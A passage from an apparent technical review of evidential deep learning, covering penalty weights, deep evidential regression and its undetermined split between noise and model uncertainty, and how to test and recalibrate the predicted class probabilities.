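If the choice of the penalty's weight also relies on unfamiliar images, those images should come from a different source than the ones in the final test. Otherwise the weight will be tuned to images that are supposed to be unfamiliar in that test.

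A weight that is too high is visible during training. The loss stops falling near the value it takes when the network predicts no evidence. For 100 classes, that value is 4.61 under the marginal likelihood, 5.18 under the expected cross-entropy and 1.00 under the squared loss. Vacuity stays above 0.99 on many training images, and accuracy drifts towards chance. A low ECE does not rule this out, because a network that guesses with low confidence is well calibrated.

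A weight that is too low is easier to miss because it does not harm accuracy. It leaves vacuity close to zero on nearly every held-out image, whether the prediction is right or wrong. This matters if the system will compare vacuity with a fixed threshold, but much less if it only ranks inputs by it. Large differences between seeds, like the 15 points for ReLU on CIFAR-10, suggest that the output function is the problem and that changing the weight will not help much.

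## Evidential regression and its penalty

A regression network predicts a number, such as the distance to each point in a photograph, instead of a class. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues extended evidential learning to this case in *Deep Evidential Regression*. Their network still outputs a second-order distribution, and its training loss still penalises misplaced evidence, but both take a different form because there are no classes to collect evidence for.

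### The normal-inverse-gamma distribution

Some ordinary regression networks output the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian. The variance represents data noise, but the output contains nothing about how uncertain μ and σ² themselves are. Evidential regression adds this by placing a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over both:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β) and μ ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/ν)

The network outputs γ, ν, α and β for each target. γ can be any number. A softplus function keeps ν and β positive, and adding 1 to a softplus keeps α above 1.

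As with the Dirichlet, some of the parameters behave like counts. In an exact Bayesian update, each observation adds 1 to ν and 0.5 to α, while β grows with the squared deviations. Amini and colleagues take three quantities from the distribution:

- **Prediction:** the mean of μ, which is γ
- **Data noise:** the mean of σ², which is β / (α − 1)
- **Model uncertainty:** the variance of μ, which is β / (ν(α − 1))

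The model uncertainty is the data noise divided by ν, as the variance of a sample mean is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements. The two add up to the total predictive variance, β(1 + ν) / (ν(α − 1)). *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) gives the total as β / (ν(α − 1)), which leaves out the data noise and halves the variance when ν is 1.

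### The Student-t loss

The main loss is the counterpart of the marginal-likelihood loss in classification. Averaging the Gaussian density over all values of μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. It is centred on γ and has 2α degrees of freedom, so its tails get lighter as α grows. Its squared scale is

τ² = β(1 + ν) / (να)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this density at the observed value y:

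L = ½ ln(π/ν) − α ln Ω + (α + ½) ln(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + ln[Γ(α) / Γ(α + ½)], with Ω = 2β(1 + ν)

For example, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 1 give a scale of 1 and four degrees of freedom. The loss is then 0.98 if the prediction is exactly right and 3.93 if it is off by 3.

### The penalty on evidence

The wrong-class penalty exempts evidence for the labelled class. Regression has no comparable way to separate good evidence from bad, because every value except the observed one is wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be used either, because it is undefined when the reference distribution has no evidence (ν = α = 0). Amini and colleagues tried a reference with a tiny amount of evidence, but the result was so sensitive to that amount that they could not get the intended effect at any penalty weight.

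They therefore multiply the absolute error by the total evidence:

penalty = |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

An error of 3 with ν = 1 and α = 2 gives a penalty of 3 × 4 = 12. Raising ν to 10 for the same error increases the penalty to 3 × 22 = 66. The weight λ scales the penalty, so with λ = 0.01 the two predictions add 0.12 and 0.66 to the loss. If the prediction is perfect, the penalty is zero however much evidence the network outputs.

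Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that ν + 2α would be a better measure of total evidence, because the distribution corresponds to ν virtual measurements of the mean and 2α of the variance. The two penalties would then be 15 and 42.

The penalty also depends on the units of the target. Converting distances from metres to centimetres makes the penalty 100 times larger, but only adds a constant to the Student-t loss. A value of λ chosen for one dataset therefore has little meaning for another unless their targets have the same scale.

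### The original experiments

Amini and colleagues first trained a network on noisy values of y = x³ for x between −4 and 4, and tested it up to ±6. With the penalty's weight λ set to 0.01, model uncertainty was small within the training range and grew outside it. As they lowered λ, the uncertainty outside the range shrank to zero, and a larger λ inflated it. The growth outside the range therefore depended on the penalty, although the penalty acts only on training points. In their reply to reviewers, they agreed that nothing guarantees high uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments to support the claim that it occurs there.

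"Deep Evidential Regression" compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout, using five passes, and ensembles of five networks on nine standard regression datasets. Evidential regression had the lowest average negative log-likelihood on seven datasets and was within 0.02 of the best on the other two. But dropout had the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE) on six datasets, including concrete strength, where its RMSE was 5.23 and evidential regression's was 5.85. Evidential predictions took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for the alternatives.

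In the largest experiment, a network with four outputs per pixel was trained on over 27,000 images to estimate depth from single photographs of indoor scenes. Amini and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each confidence level with the share of true values that fell within the corresponding interval. They also tested whether uncertainty could separate the indoor scenes from outdoor driving scenes. The table gives size, time and RMSE for five networks or five dropout passes.

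| Method | Parameters (millions) | Time (ms) | RMSE | Calibration error | AUROC, outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 7.8 | 31 | 0.031 | 0.126 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble | 39.2 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 1.00 |
| Evidential | 7.8 | 3 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.99 |

The evidential network matched the ensemble with a fifth of the parameters. But the calibration test used only the model uncertainty as the width of the prediction. Errors also include data noise, so a correct estimate of model uncertainty should be too narrow wherever the data are noisy. The good calibration suggests that this output was measuring the overall spread of the errors rather than model uncertainty alone.

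### The data do not determine the split

The network outputs four parameters, but the Student-t likelihood depends only on γ, α and τ. Different combinations of ν and β can give the same τ, and then no observation can distinguish between them. Meinert and colleagues identified this as the method's central flaw.

The table shows four such combinations, all with α = 2 and an error of 3.

| ν | β | Data noise | Model uncertainty | Total variance | Student-t loss | Penalty |
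|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 | 3.93 | 66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.93 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 | 3.93 | 6.06 |

The likelihood and the total variance are the same in every row, but the share of the variance due to model uncertainty ranges from 9% to 99%. This share equals 1 / (1 + ν), so it depends only on ν, which the data do not determine.

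The losses in the rows differ only because of the penalty, which is always smaller when ν is smaller. Whatever the data look like, the loss is therefore lowest at ν = 0, where all the uncertainty counts as model uncertainty. More data would not change this, because noisy labels keep the average error above zero even for a perfect model, so the penalty keeps pushing ν down. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, likewise warns that the model uncertainty from evidential methods may not vanish with infinite data.

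Some later work, such as the particle physics study *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), adds the penalty to address the degeneracy of the parameters. The penalty does select a single solution, but that solution is unrelated to the model's epistemic uncertainty.

### Why it works anyway

Training normally stops long before ν reaches zero. To see what determines the value of ν, Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 random seeds, using 1,000 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 3. As in the original experiment, model uncertainty was high outside the training range. But the estimated data noise peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, less than a quarter of the true value, while the scale τ was close to 3.

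They also found α close to 2 throughout the training range. Together, these values imply that ν was about 0.03 at the peak. The method therefore attributed about 97% of the variance there to model uncertainty, although the region was full of training data and nearly all of the variance was noise.

Meinert and colleagues attribute the useful part of the result to the speed of learning. The gradient of the penalty with respect to ν is proportional to the error, so where the network takes longer to fit the data, errors stay large for longer and push ν further down. The final ν in each region therefore depends mainly on how quickly the network learned there, and slow learning often coincides with a lack of data.

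This depends on ν falling slowly. A similar penalty attached to other likelihoods drove ν to practically zero, even with a very small λ. In evidential regression, τ depends on ν as well as on α and β, which delays the fall. By the time τ is right, the errors are small and the penalty is weak. The redundant parameter therefore helps keep the uncertainty scores useful, although it also makes the split meaningless.

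The depth experiment by Meinert and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation for evidential regression's good results on photographs. The model uncertainty was nearly the same as τ, which mainly describes the spread of the errors. They then trained an ordinary Gaussian network with no second-order distribution. As training continued, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes. Much of evidential regression's success at detecting unfamiliar images may come from a predicted standard deviation that any Gaussian network can learn. Meinert and colleagues can only speculate about why this standard deviation rises on such images.

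### Attempts to fix the split

Meinert and colleagues propose using τ to measure data noise and 1/√ν to measure model uncertainty instead. In the table above, τ is 1 in every row, so the data do determine the new noise estimate, but 1/√ν still varies from 0.3 to 10. On the depth task, 1/√ν was also less useful than the original measure of model uncertainty, and Meinert and colleagues conclude that they cannot fundamentally repair the method.

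The penalty also lowers ν in noisy regions, because errors are large there, even where the model has plenty of data. Meinert and colleagues demonstrated this with a flat signal that had a narrow pulse in the middle and ten times as much noise on the right as on the left. The original penalty gave lopsided model uncertainty around the pulse. Dividing the error by the predicted noise level made the uncertainty symmetric, though results varied more between runs. Amini and colleagues had used a similar penalty in a supplementary experiment, where it separated a noisy region from regions without data. The scaled penalty also doesn't depend on the units of the data, which is a good reason to prefer it.

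*Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) instead fixes the ratio between the two evidence counts, which leaves three parameters and a loss that needs no penalty. In the notation used here, 2α = rν for a constant r. But for a given α, r then determines how the total variance is split between data noise and model uncertainty. With α = 2 and a total variance of 2, r = 1 gives 1.6 of data noise and 0.4 of model uncertainty, while r = 4 gives 1 of each. The evidence also depends on the shape of the predictive distribution's tails, which reflects how the errors are distributed, not how many examples the network has seen.

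*Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) returns to the Kullback–Leibler divergence and avoids the undefined case. Its reference distribution takes γ and ν from the prediction, sets α to 1, and sets β to β_r, a value the user chooses for the task. The penalty is the absolute error times the divergence from this reference. Because ν is the same in both distributions, it drops out of the divergence, and the penalty acts only on α and β.

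This gives the split a finite optimum. For a fixed α, the divergence is lowest at β = αβ_r. With α = 2 and τ = 1, setting β_r = 0.5 gives β = 1 and ν = 1, which splits the variance evenly between noise and model uncertainty. Setting β_r = 0.2 gives β = 0.4 and ν = 0.25, which assigns 80% of the variance to model uncertainty. The new penalty prevents ν from drifting to zero, but how much of the uncertainty counts as noise depends on the user's choice of β_r.

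*HERE* (2026), a robotics method that builds a map from camera images, avoids the problem by storing evidence and summary statistics for different parts of the map, rather than learning the evidence as a free output. It computes the four parameters from these stored values with Bayes' rule, so the parameters have their proper meaning as counts. This is the most convincing solution, but it requires observations that can be assigned to a place and accumulated there, and most regression datasets have only one label for each input.

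### Attempts to fix the gradients

Regression also has a version of the zero-evidence region. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, show that the gradient for α vanishes as α approaches 1, because the softplus function becomes flat there. A prediction with very high uncertainty may then stay that way. They add the term

−|y − γ| × ln(exp(α − 1) − 1)

With softplus outputs, the logarithm equals the network's raw output for α, before the softplus. The term's gradient with respect to that output is therefore −|y − γ| everywhere, so the term raises α in proportion to the error.

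Ye and colleagues tested this on the same indoor depth dataset. In one set of runs they forced α close to 1 at the start of training. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Start of training | Original loss | Without penalty | With the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.029 |
| α forced close to 1 | 0.226 | 0.225 | 0.024 |

The term clearly helped in these runs, but the original method's calibration error of 0.137 is puzzling. Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033, about a quarter of that, with the same dataset, type of network and penalty weight. A difference that large makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to another implementation.

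The new term also works against the original penalty, which lowers α when the error is large. If the new term's weight is greater than λ, the two together raise α on every error. Since the new term does not involve ν, it leaves the split between data noise and model uncertainty undetermined.

In *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) examine the prediction γ instead. They show that its gradient vanishes as ν approaches 0, so the network stops improving its predictions on hard examples and accounts for the errors as uncertainty.

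This happens only if β does not fall along with ν. For an error of 3 with α = 2 and β = 1, lowering ν from 1 to 0.01 reduces the gradient from 1.15 to 0.07, because the predicted width τ grows from 1 to about 7. If β falls to 0.02 as well, τ stays at 1 and the gradient at 1.15. The gradient therefore shrinks because the predicted width is too large relative to the error, not because ν itself is low.

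They add an error term weighted by the inverse of the total variance, which training treats as a constant. They say this guarantees that γ always has a gradient. But the weight, like the original gradient, shrinks as the variance grows. In the same example it falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the added term is weakest where the original loss gives γ too little gradient.

The results are nevertheless mostly positive. The table shows five of the nine standard datasets, with lower values better throughout.

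| Dataset | RMSE, original | RMSE, new term | Log-likelihood loss, original | Log-likelihood loss, new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.06 | 2.67 | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| Concrete | 5.85 | 5.82 | 3.01 | 3.11 |
| Power plant | 4.23 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 2.58 |
| Protein | 4.64 | 4.18 | 2.63 | 2.69 |
| Yacht | 1.57 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 0.94 |

RMSE improved on eight datasets and was unchanged on the ninth. The log-likelihood loss improved on six and worsened on two. The figures for the original method exactly match those from 2020, so Wu and colleagues probably did not rerun it, and some of the difference may come from the training setup. The power-plant result stands out because dropout, ensembles and two other evidential versions all had an RMSE between 4.02 and 4.23.

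They also predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins and how positive film reviews were. On one of the two drug datasets, calibration error fell from 0.08 to 0.05, but the log-likelihood loss worsened. On the reviews, mean squared error fell from 0.54 to 0.52, while calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.11. The term seems reasonable for improving predictions but unreliable for improving uncertainty estimates.

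### Instability during training

If the data do not determine ν, its value may keep changing after the predictions have settled. *ELECTRIC* (Wang, 2026) reports such instability in reconstructing computed tomography (CT) images from low-dose X-ray scans. The network predicts a clean image and its model uncertainty, and the reconstruction relies less on the prediction where the uncertainty is high. With a single network, the pattern of model uncertainty was unstable from one training epoch to the next.

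Wang therefore saved eight versions of the network from late in the same training run and averaged their predictions and model uncertainties. He averaged these instead of ν, α and β because averaging the parameters does not average the distributions. The method needs only one training run, but its eight forward passes remove the speed advantage over an ensemble. The eight versions are also more alike than independently trained networks, so their average may hide a shared error.

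The averaged uncertainty was moderately informative. On 17 image slices from two patients whose scans Wang had not used in training, the median rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error was 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. The 20% of points with the lowest uncertainty had an average error that was 58% of the average over all points. Using the uncertainty to adjust the reconstruction gave an RMSE of 0.0146, compared with 0.0156 when the prediction had the same influence everywhere. Wang did not test whether the uncertainty values were calibrated.

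For future work, Wang also proposes a network that predicts the size, mean and spread of an imaginary dataset, which Bayes' rule would turn into the four parameters. This would exclude parameter combinations that no dataset could produce. Starting from α = 1, for example, it takes two observations to reach α = 2, and they would also add 2 to ν, so the values of α ≈ 2 and ν ≈ 0.03 in the cubic experiment would be impossible. But the size of the imaginary dataset would still be a learned output, and Wang has not yet tested the idea.

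### What remains usable

The undetermined split between ν and β does not affect the prediction γ or the scale τ. A user can therefore treat the network as an ordinary probabilistic regression model and check its Student-t distribution against held-out data. The split does no harm if only the total variance matters.

The model uncertainty can still help rank inputs, for example to decide which predictions a person should check. Meinert and colleagues consider the method valuable for this purpose because the exact uncertainty value matters little if the only response to high uncertainty is to reject the prediction. Jürgens and colleagues make a similar point about detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing new training examples, since both tasks need only relative scores. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) reports successful use of the method in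 catalyst research.

The ranking needs a separate test, preferably over several seeds and several late epochs. A Gaussian network with two outputs is the natural baseline, since its predicted variance may rank inputs equally well without a penalty to tune. The user should not act on the split itself, for instance by collecting more data because 90% of the variance is classed as model uncertainty. With the original penalty, that percentage could change with longer training even if the network's predictions and total variance stayed the same.

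## Testing whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated

The class probabilities a user acts on are the means of the Dirichlet distribution. Published results on their calibration vary widely. The means are often close to the observed frequencies when there are few classes and the penalty is weak, but they are far too low when there are many classes and the penalty is strong.

### Why many classes make a network underconfident

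Suppose a network puts all its evidence e on one of K classes. The mean probability of that class is (e + 1) / (e + K), so reaching a probability p takes evidence of

e = (pK − 1) / (1 − p).

| Mean probability | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 8 | 98 | 998 |
| 0.95 | 18 | 170 | 1,880 | 18,980 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 890 | 9,800 | 98,900 |

The added 1s cause the increase. With 100 classes, a mean of 0.95 for one class leaves 0.05 for the added 1s of the other 99, so S has to be 99/0.05 = 1,980. To produce the required evidence, the logit has to rise from 5.1 for ten classes to 7.5 for 100 with an exponential output, and from 170 to 1,880 with softplus.

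A penalty on evidence makes high predicted probabilities hard to reach. The effect is easiest to calculate for the full penalty combined with the expected cross-entropy. For a single example and a penalty weight of λ, the loss is lowest when the labelled class has evidence of 1/λ. The mean predicted probability of that class can then reach 0.95 only if λ is at most about 0.006 for ten classes, or 0.0005 for a hundred.

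The wrong-class penalty lowers evidence for the labelled class indirectly, through the shared weights, because it penalises evidence for "tiger" on every image of a leopard and evidence for "leopard" on every image of a tiger. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Chen and colleagues, the true class had average evidence of 283 with this penalty, which gave a mean predicted probability of 96%. The same evidence in a network with 100 classes would give only 74%.

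### Calibration error on CIFAR-100

Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 with the marginal-likelihood loss and measured their expected calibration error (ECE) at different weights of the wrong-class penalty. They compared the standard network with one that also had their right-class term, which keeps training images from getting stuck in the zero-evidence region. At most weights the two were about equally well calibrated. As the weight rose, both became more underconfident and their ECE increased.

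At a weight of 1, the standard network's ECE improved to 1.6%, but its accuracy fell to 34.3% and its predictions for many test images were nearly uniform. The network with the right-class term kept an accuracy of about 70%, with an ECE of 26.4%. ECE alone would therefore make the standard network look far better, even though it was much less accurate.

The working network was underconfident. If it was underconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence, so its average confidence was about 44%. With all the evidence on one class, that corresponds to evidence of about 77, which would give a confidence of 90% in a ten-class problem.

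The standard network's average confidence must have been within 1.6 points of its accuracy, because the ECE is never smaller than the gap between them. The network therefore cannot have been guessing on every image. A network would have an accuracy of about 35% and an ECE of zero if it guessed on 60% of the images and classified the rest with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.85. The collapse was also less complete than in the earlier runs at this weight, where accuracy averaged 2.6%.

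Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report a more extreme case, from the two CIFAR-100 models that differed only in their annealing. The working model had an ECE of 0.075, while the collapsed one had an ECE of 0.0025 and an accuracy of 1%. Like the classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10%, the collapsed model was well calibrated but couldn't tell the classes apart.

### What to report beside ECE

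Accuracy is the simplest safeguard because it reveals both collapses. A proper score also helps. This is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so it penalizes both miscalibration and uninformative predictions. Two common proper scores are the log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score, which is the squared error summed over the classes. The table compares three invented classifiers with 100 classes. Each has the same confidence on every input and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes.

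| Classifier | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Underconfident | 70% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.13 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.51 |

The guessing classifier ties with the calibrated one on ECE, but both proper scores rank the guessing classifier last by a wide margin. They penalize the underconfident classifier relatively little.

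A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence for each bin, with perfect calibration on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence and points below it overconfidence, a distinction the ECE loses by taking absolute values. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki add a histogram of confidence for right and wrong predictions, which shows how many mistakes the model makes at high confidence. A collapsed model's predictions all fall in one or two bins at the far left.

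Accuracy against coverage (the share of inputs that the model answers), as used in selective classification, instead tests whether the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its errors. In another CIFAR-100 comparison by Pandey and colleagues, a network with exponential outputs correctly classified 75.8% of all test images, 86.2% of its most confident four-fifths and 96.5% of its most confident half. A perfect ranking by confidence would have given 94.7% and 100% for the last two. The right-class term changed the network's figures by less than 0.3 percentage points. A ReLU network correctly classified 55.5% of all images but 99.2% of its most confident tenth, so even a poorly trained network's confidence can identify some images that it is likely to classify correctly.

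Good calibration doesn't guarantee good coverage, the share of inputs a model classifies when it can withhold predictions. On DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki had two evidential models withhold predictions for the images with the highest Dirichlet variance. They set the threshold on held-out data to allow an error rate of 10%. The better calibrated model classified 56% of the test images with 91.4% accuracy. The worse calibrated one classified 63% with 91.3% accuracy, so it was more useful at that threshold.

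### Six set-ups on four datasets

These two models came from a larger comparison of six evidential set-ups. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained each set-up ten times, starting from an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. Besides the two CIFAR collections and DermaMNIST, they used APTOS, which has 3,662 retinal photographs in five classes.

On CIFAR-100, the best calibrated set-up used softplus outputs, the squared loss, and a full penalty that grew slowly during training. It also left out the added 1, so αₖ equalled the evidence apart from a tiny minimum value. Its reliability curve stayed close to the diagonal, and 5.3% of its wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. A set-up that differed only in keeping the added 1 had erratic calibration at low confidence. This fits the arithmetic above, because without the added 1 the number of classes no longer lowers the mean. Set-ups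 without the added 1 also tended to have a lower log loss on this dataset.

The set-up with exponential outputs, which kept the added 1, was the worst calibrated on CIFAR-100. It was overconfident, and 18.2% of its wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. The networks of Pandey and colleagues were instead underconfident. Both groups used exponential outputs and the same images, but the loss, the type and strength of the penalty, and the pretraining all differed. So evidential networks with many classes are not necessarily underconfident; it depends on how much evidence the training allows.

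The order was reversed on DermaMNIST. The exponential set-up was the best calibrated there, with little variation between runs. A model with softplus outputs, the expected cross-entropy and a penalty on the logarithm of the total evidence was the worst. The same model had a high log loss on APTOS, and its number of confident mistakes varied from run to run. The differences on CIFAR-10 were modest. No set-up was best on all four datasets, so a developer can't choose one for its calibration without testing it on their own data.

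The medical results are also less certain than the CIFAR ones because their test sets are small. Each test set is only a tenth of its dataset, which for APTOS is about 366 images. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 37 images, and its accuracy would have a standard error of up to about eight percentage points.

### Data with known probabilities

With ordinary test data, nobody knows the true class probability for a particular input, so calibration can only be measured as an average over many inputs. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by generating their own data. Each input was a point in a plane, with a random direction from the centre and a distance drawn from a different distribution for each of two classes, so a formula gives the true class probability at every point. The classes overlapped so much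 that even a perfect classifier would have been right only about 74% of the time.

They made two such datasets and trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points. The evidential network had softplus outputs and was trained on the expected cross-entropy plus a wrong-class penalty with a weight of 0.02 or less. The other methods included an ensemble of 20 networks, dropout, and two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks.

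All six methods were reasonably well calibrated wherever training points were common, and they got closer to the true probabilities as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues plot the calibration scores without listing them, and the scores were noisy enough that different ones ranked the methods differently, so the study doesn't establish whether the evidential network or the ensemble was better calibrated. Its results do show that evidential training can give accurate probabilities on a problem with a lot of data noise. The conditions were favourable, because with two classes a mean probability of 0.95 requires evidence of only 18, and there was almost no penalty on evidence.

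Beyond a certain distance from the centre of the data, the neural networks' predicted probabilities were accurate only where the true probability happened to match the way the networks extrapolate. On one of the two datasets, the networks were overconfident in the bins close to 1. Such errors barely affect the ECE over the whole test set, because few test points lie that far out.

Much further from the data, the other neural methods gave one class a probability of almost exactly 1, but on one dataset the evidential network's estimates were noisy and centred on about 0.9. In an extra test with two identical classes, it was the only neural method that gave the correct probability of 0.5 far from the data, provided the penalty was small enough. The softplus output probably explains both results. Far from the data, the logits of a network with ReLU hidden units change in proportion to distance.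 Softmax turns a growing difference between two logits into certainty, but softplus keeps their ratio. If the evidence for one class grows nine times as fast as the evidence for the other, its mean probability approaches 0.9.

Some real datasets allow a similar test because many people have labelled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Hofman and colleagues used three smaller datasets of this type to compare predicted probabilities with the share of people who chose each label. The average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, was between 0.17 and 0.30. All the methods they compared this way were based on ensembles. The same test would be valuable for evidential networks.

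### The probly benchmark

The *probly* benchmark from the same group covers more than 20 methods, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning's research note *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026). The benchmark's main comparison uses task performance rather than calibration error. Its selective classification test is still relevant here because it ranks the evidential network's predictions by the entropy of the mean, which depends only on the class probabilities.

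The evidential network used exponential outputs, the squared loss and the penalty weights given earlier. The table gives averages over three runs. Each selective score is the accuracy averaged over all rejection rates, and the last two columns give the AUROC for images very unlike the training data.

| Method | Selective, CIFAR-10 | Selective, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images, ImageNet |
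|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.779 |
| Ordinary network, temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.803 |
| Evidential network | 0.987 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.820 |

The gaps look small because even the least certain predictions are often right. Expressed as errors, the evidential network averaged 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary network 0.7%. On ImageNet the figures were 9.3% and 7.3%. These scores combine accuracy with ranking, so they don't show which of the two caused the gaps. On unfamiliar images, the difference between the networks was within the variation between runs for CIFAR-10 but clear for ImageNet.

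Hofman and colleagues also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. On a dataset of handwritten capital letters, the evidential network's accuracy averaged 18% over the rounds, while an ordinary network that picked its examples at random averaged 93%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 62% and 79%. Poor choices of examples cannot explain an accuracy as low as 18%. The evidential network probably failed to learn the 26 letters at all, which would be consistent with the collapses that the squared loss and a penalty caused on CIFAR-100.

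The benchmark is strong evidence against using this set-up by default. It is weaker evidence against the alternatives, because the marginal-likelihood loss did better than the squared loss on CIFAR-100, which has many classes.

### Vacuity is not a confidence

Some authors compute the ECE of an evidential model from 1 − u, where u is the vacuity, instead of from the largest mean probability. But 1 − u is the sum of all the belief masses, so it does not depend on which class the evidence supports. Predictions from Dirichlet(50,50,50) and Dirichlet(1,1,1) both have a one-in-three chance of being right, but 1 − u is 0.98 for the first and 0 for the second. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have a large ECE by this measure.

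Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view Random-set Learning*, use both scores in one comparison of methods for multi-view classification, where a model combines several descriptions of the same object, such as an image and a text. They score eight evidential methods by 1 − u, and score their own method (MRSL) and three others by the largest class probability. The table shows five of these methods on leaves from 100 plant species and on handwritten digits.

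| Method | Confidence score | Leaves, accuracy (%) | Leaves, ECE (%) | Digits, accuracy (%) | Digits, ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 1 − u | 87.6 | 81.5 | 97.3 | 15.9 |
| ECML | 1 − u | 91.8 | 88.4 | 97.1 | 60.2 |
| ETF | 1 − u | 96.6 | 91.2 | 96.7 | 27.3 |
| UVF | Largest probability | 99.6 | 1.3 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| MRSL | Largest probability | 99.8 | 0.3 | 98.9 | 1.0 |

The wrong score does not explain the very large errors in the first three rows. The largest mean probability equals the largest belief mass plus u/K, so it can exceed 1 − u by at most u/K, which is no more than 0.01 with 100 classes. If all of TMC's bins were underconfident on the leaves, its average 1 − u was about 6%, and its average largest probability was at most 7%. Its ECE would then have been about 80% even with the right score.

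TMC's low confidence on the leaves is therefore real, and the large number of classes explains it. With 100 classes, a 1 − u of 6% means total evidence of only about 6. That can be enough to pick the correct species nearly nine times out of ten, but adding 1 for each of the 100 classes keeps the predicted probabilities low. For ECML on the ten digits, the right score could have raised the average confidence of 37% by at most about six points, still far below its accuracy of 97%.

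The choice between 1 − u and the largest probability as the confidence score matters more with fewer classes. With two classes and no evidence, 1 − u is 0 and the largest probability is 0.5. The choice also matters when the evidence conflicts, because using 1 − u then hides overconfidence instead of creating underconfidence.

In the same comparison, TMC's ECE on a dataset of prokaryotes also looks misleadingly low. It was 8.8%, the second lowest of the twelve methods, but TMC's accuracy was 56.76% in every run, the same as ETF's. Both methods were probably predicting the most common class every time.

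### Fine-tuned language models

Language models fine-tuned on small datasets are often overconfident, the opposite of the problem with the leaves. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* that ordinary evidential training overfits in this setting and makes the Dirichlet too concentrated. To keep only the information that helps predict the label, they add an information bottleneck, which penalizes how much information about the input passes into the evidence. Unlike the wrong-class penalty, the bottleneck also limits evidence for the labelled class, so it could cause underconfidence in tasks with many classes. The risk is lower for multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers.

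In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues measure a language model's uncertainty by generating several answers and checking how much their meanings differ. This method doesn't use a Dirichlet output, so it doesn't show how well evidential training works here.

### Recalibration after training

The usual way to correct a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. T is chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. A T below 1 makes the predictions more confident, but no value of T changes the predicted class. To apply temperature scaling to an evidential network, one can raise its mean probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1.

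For the invented underconfident classifier above, T = 0.8 would raise the confidence from 0.44 to 0.70 and eliminate the calibration error. Multiplying the evidence by 3 would do the same, but it would also lower the vacuity from 0.57 to 0.30. Multiplying the evidence this way is equivalent to reducing the added constant from 1 to 1/3 after training. Multiplying the αₖ would not change the confidence, because their proportions would stay the same. If the system also uses vacuity, temperature scaling of the means is safer because it leaves the Dirichlet unchanged.

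A real network's errors are less uniform, so one constant may not fit every bin. Hofman and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to an ordinary network, with mixed results. On ImageNet, it improved the detection of unfamiliar images but lowered the selective score from 0.927 to 0.914. The predicted classes did not change, so the drop came entirely from a worse ranking by entropy. The coverage test is worth repeating after recalibrating an evidential network.

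Recalibration works best on a network that is accurate but underconfident, like the one with 70% accuracy and an ECE of 26.4%. It can't fix a collapsed network, because the nearly uniform outputs contain too little information to sharpen. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also note that temperature scaling needs its own held-out data and becomes less reliable when later inputs differ from those data.

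## Testing whether the model-uncertainty score measures knowledge

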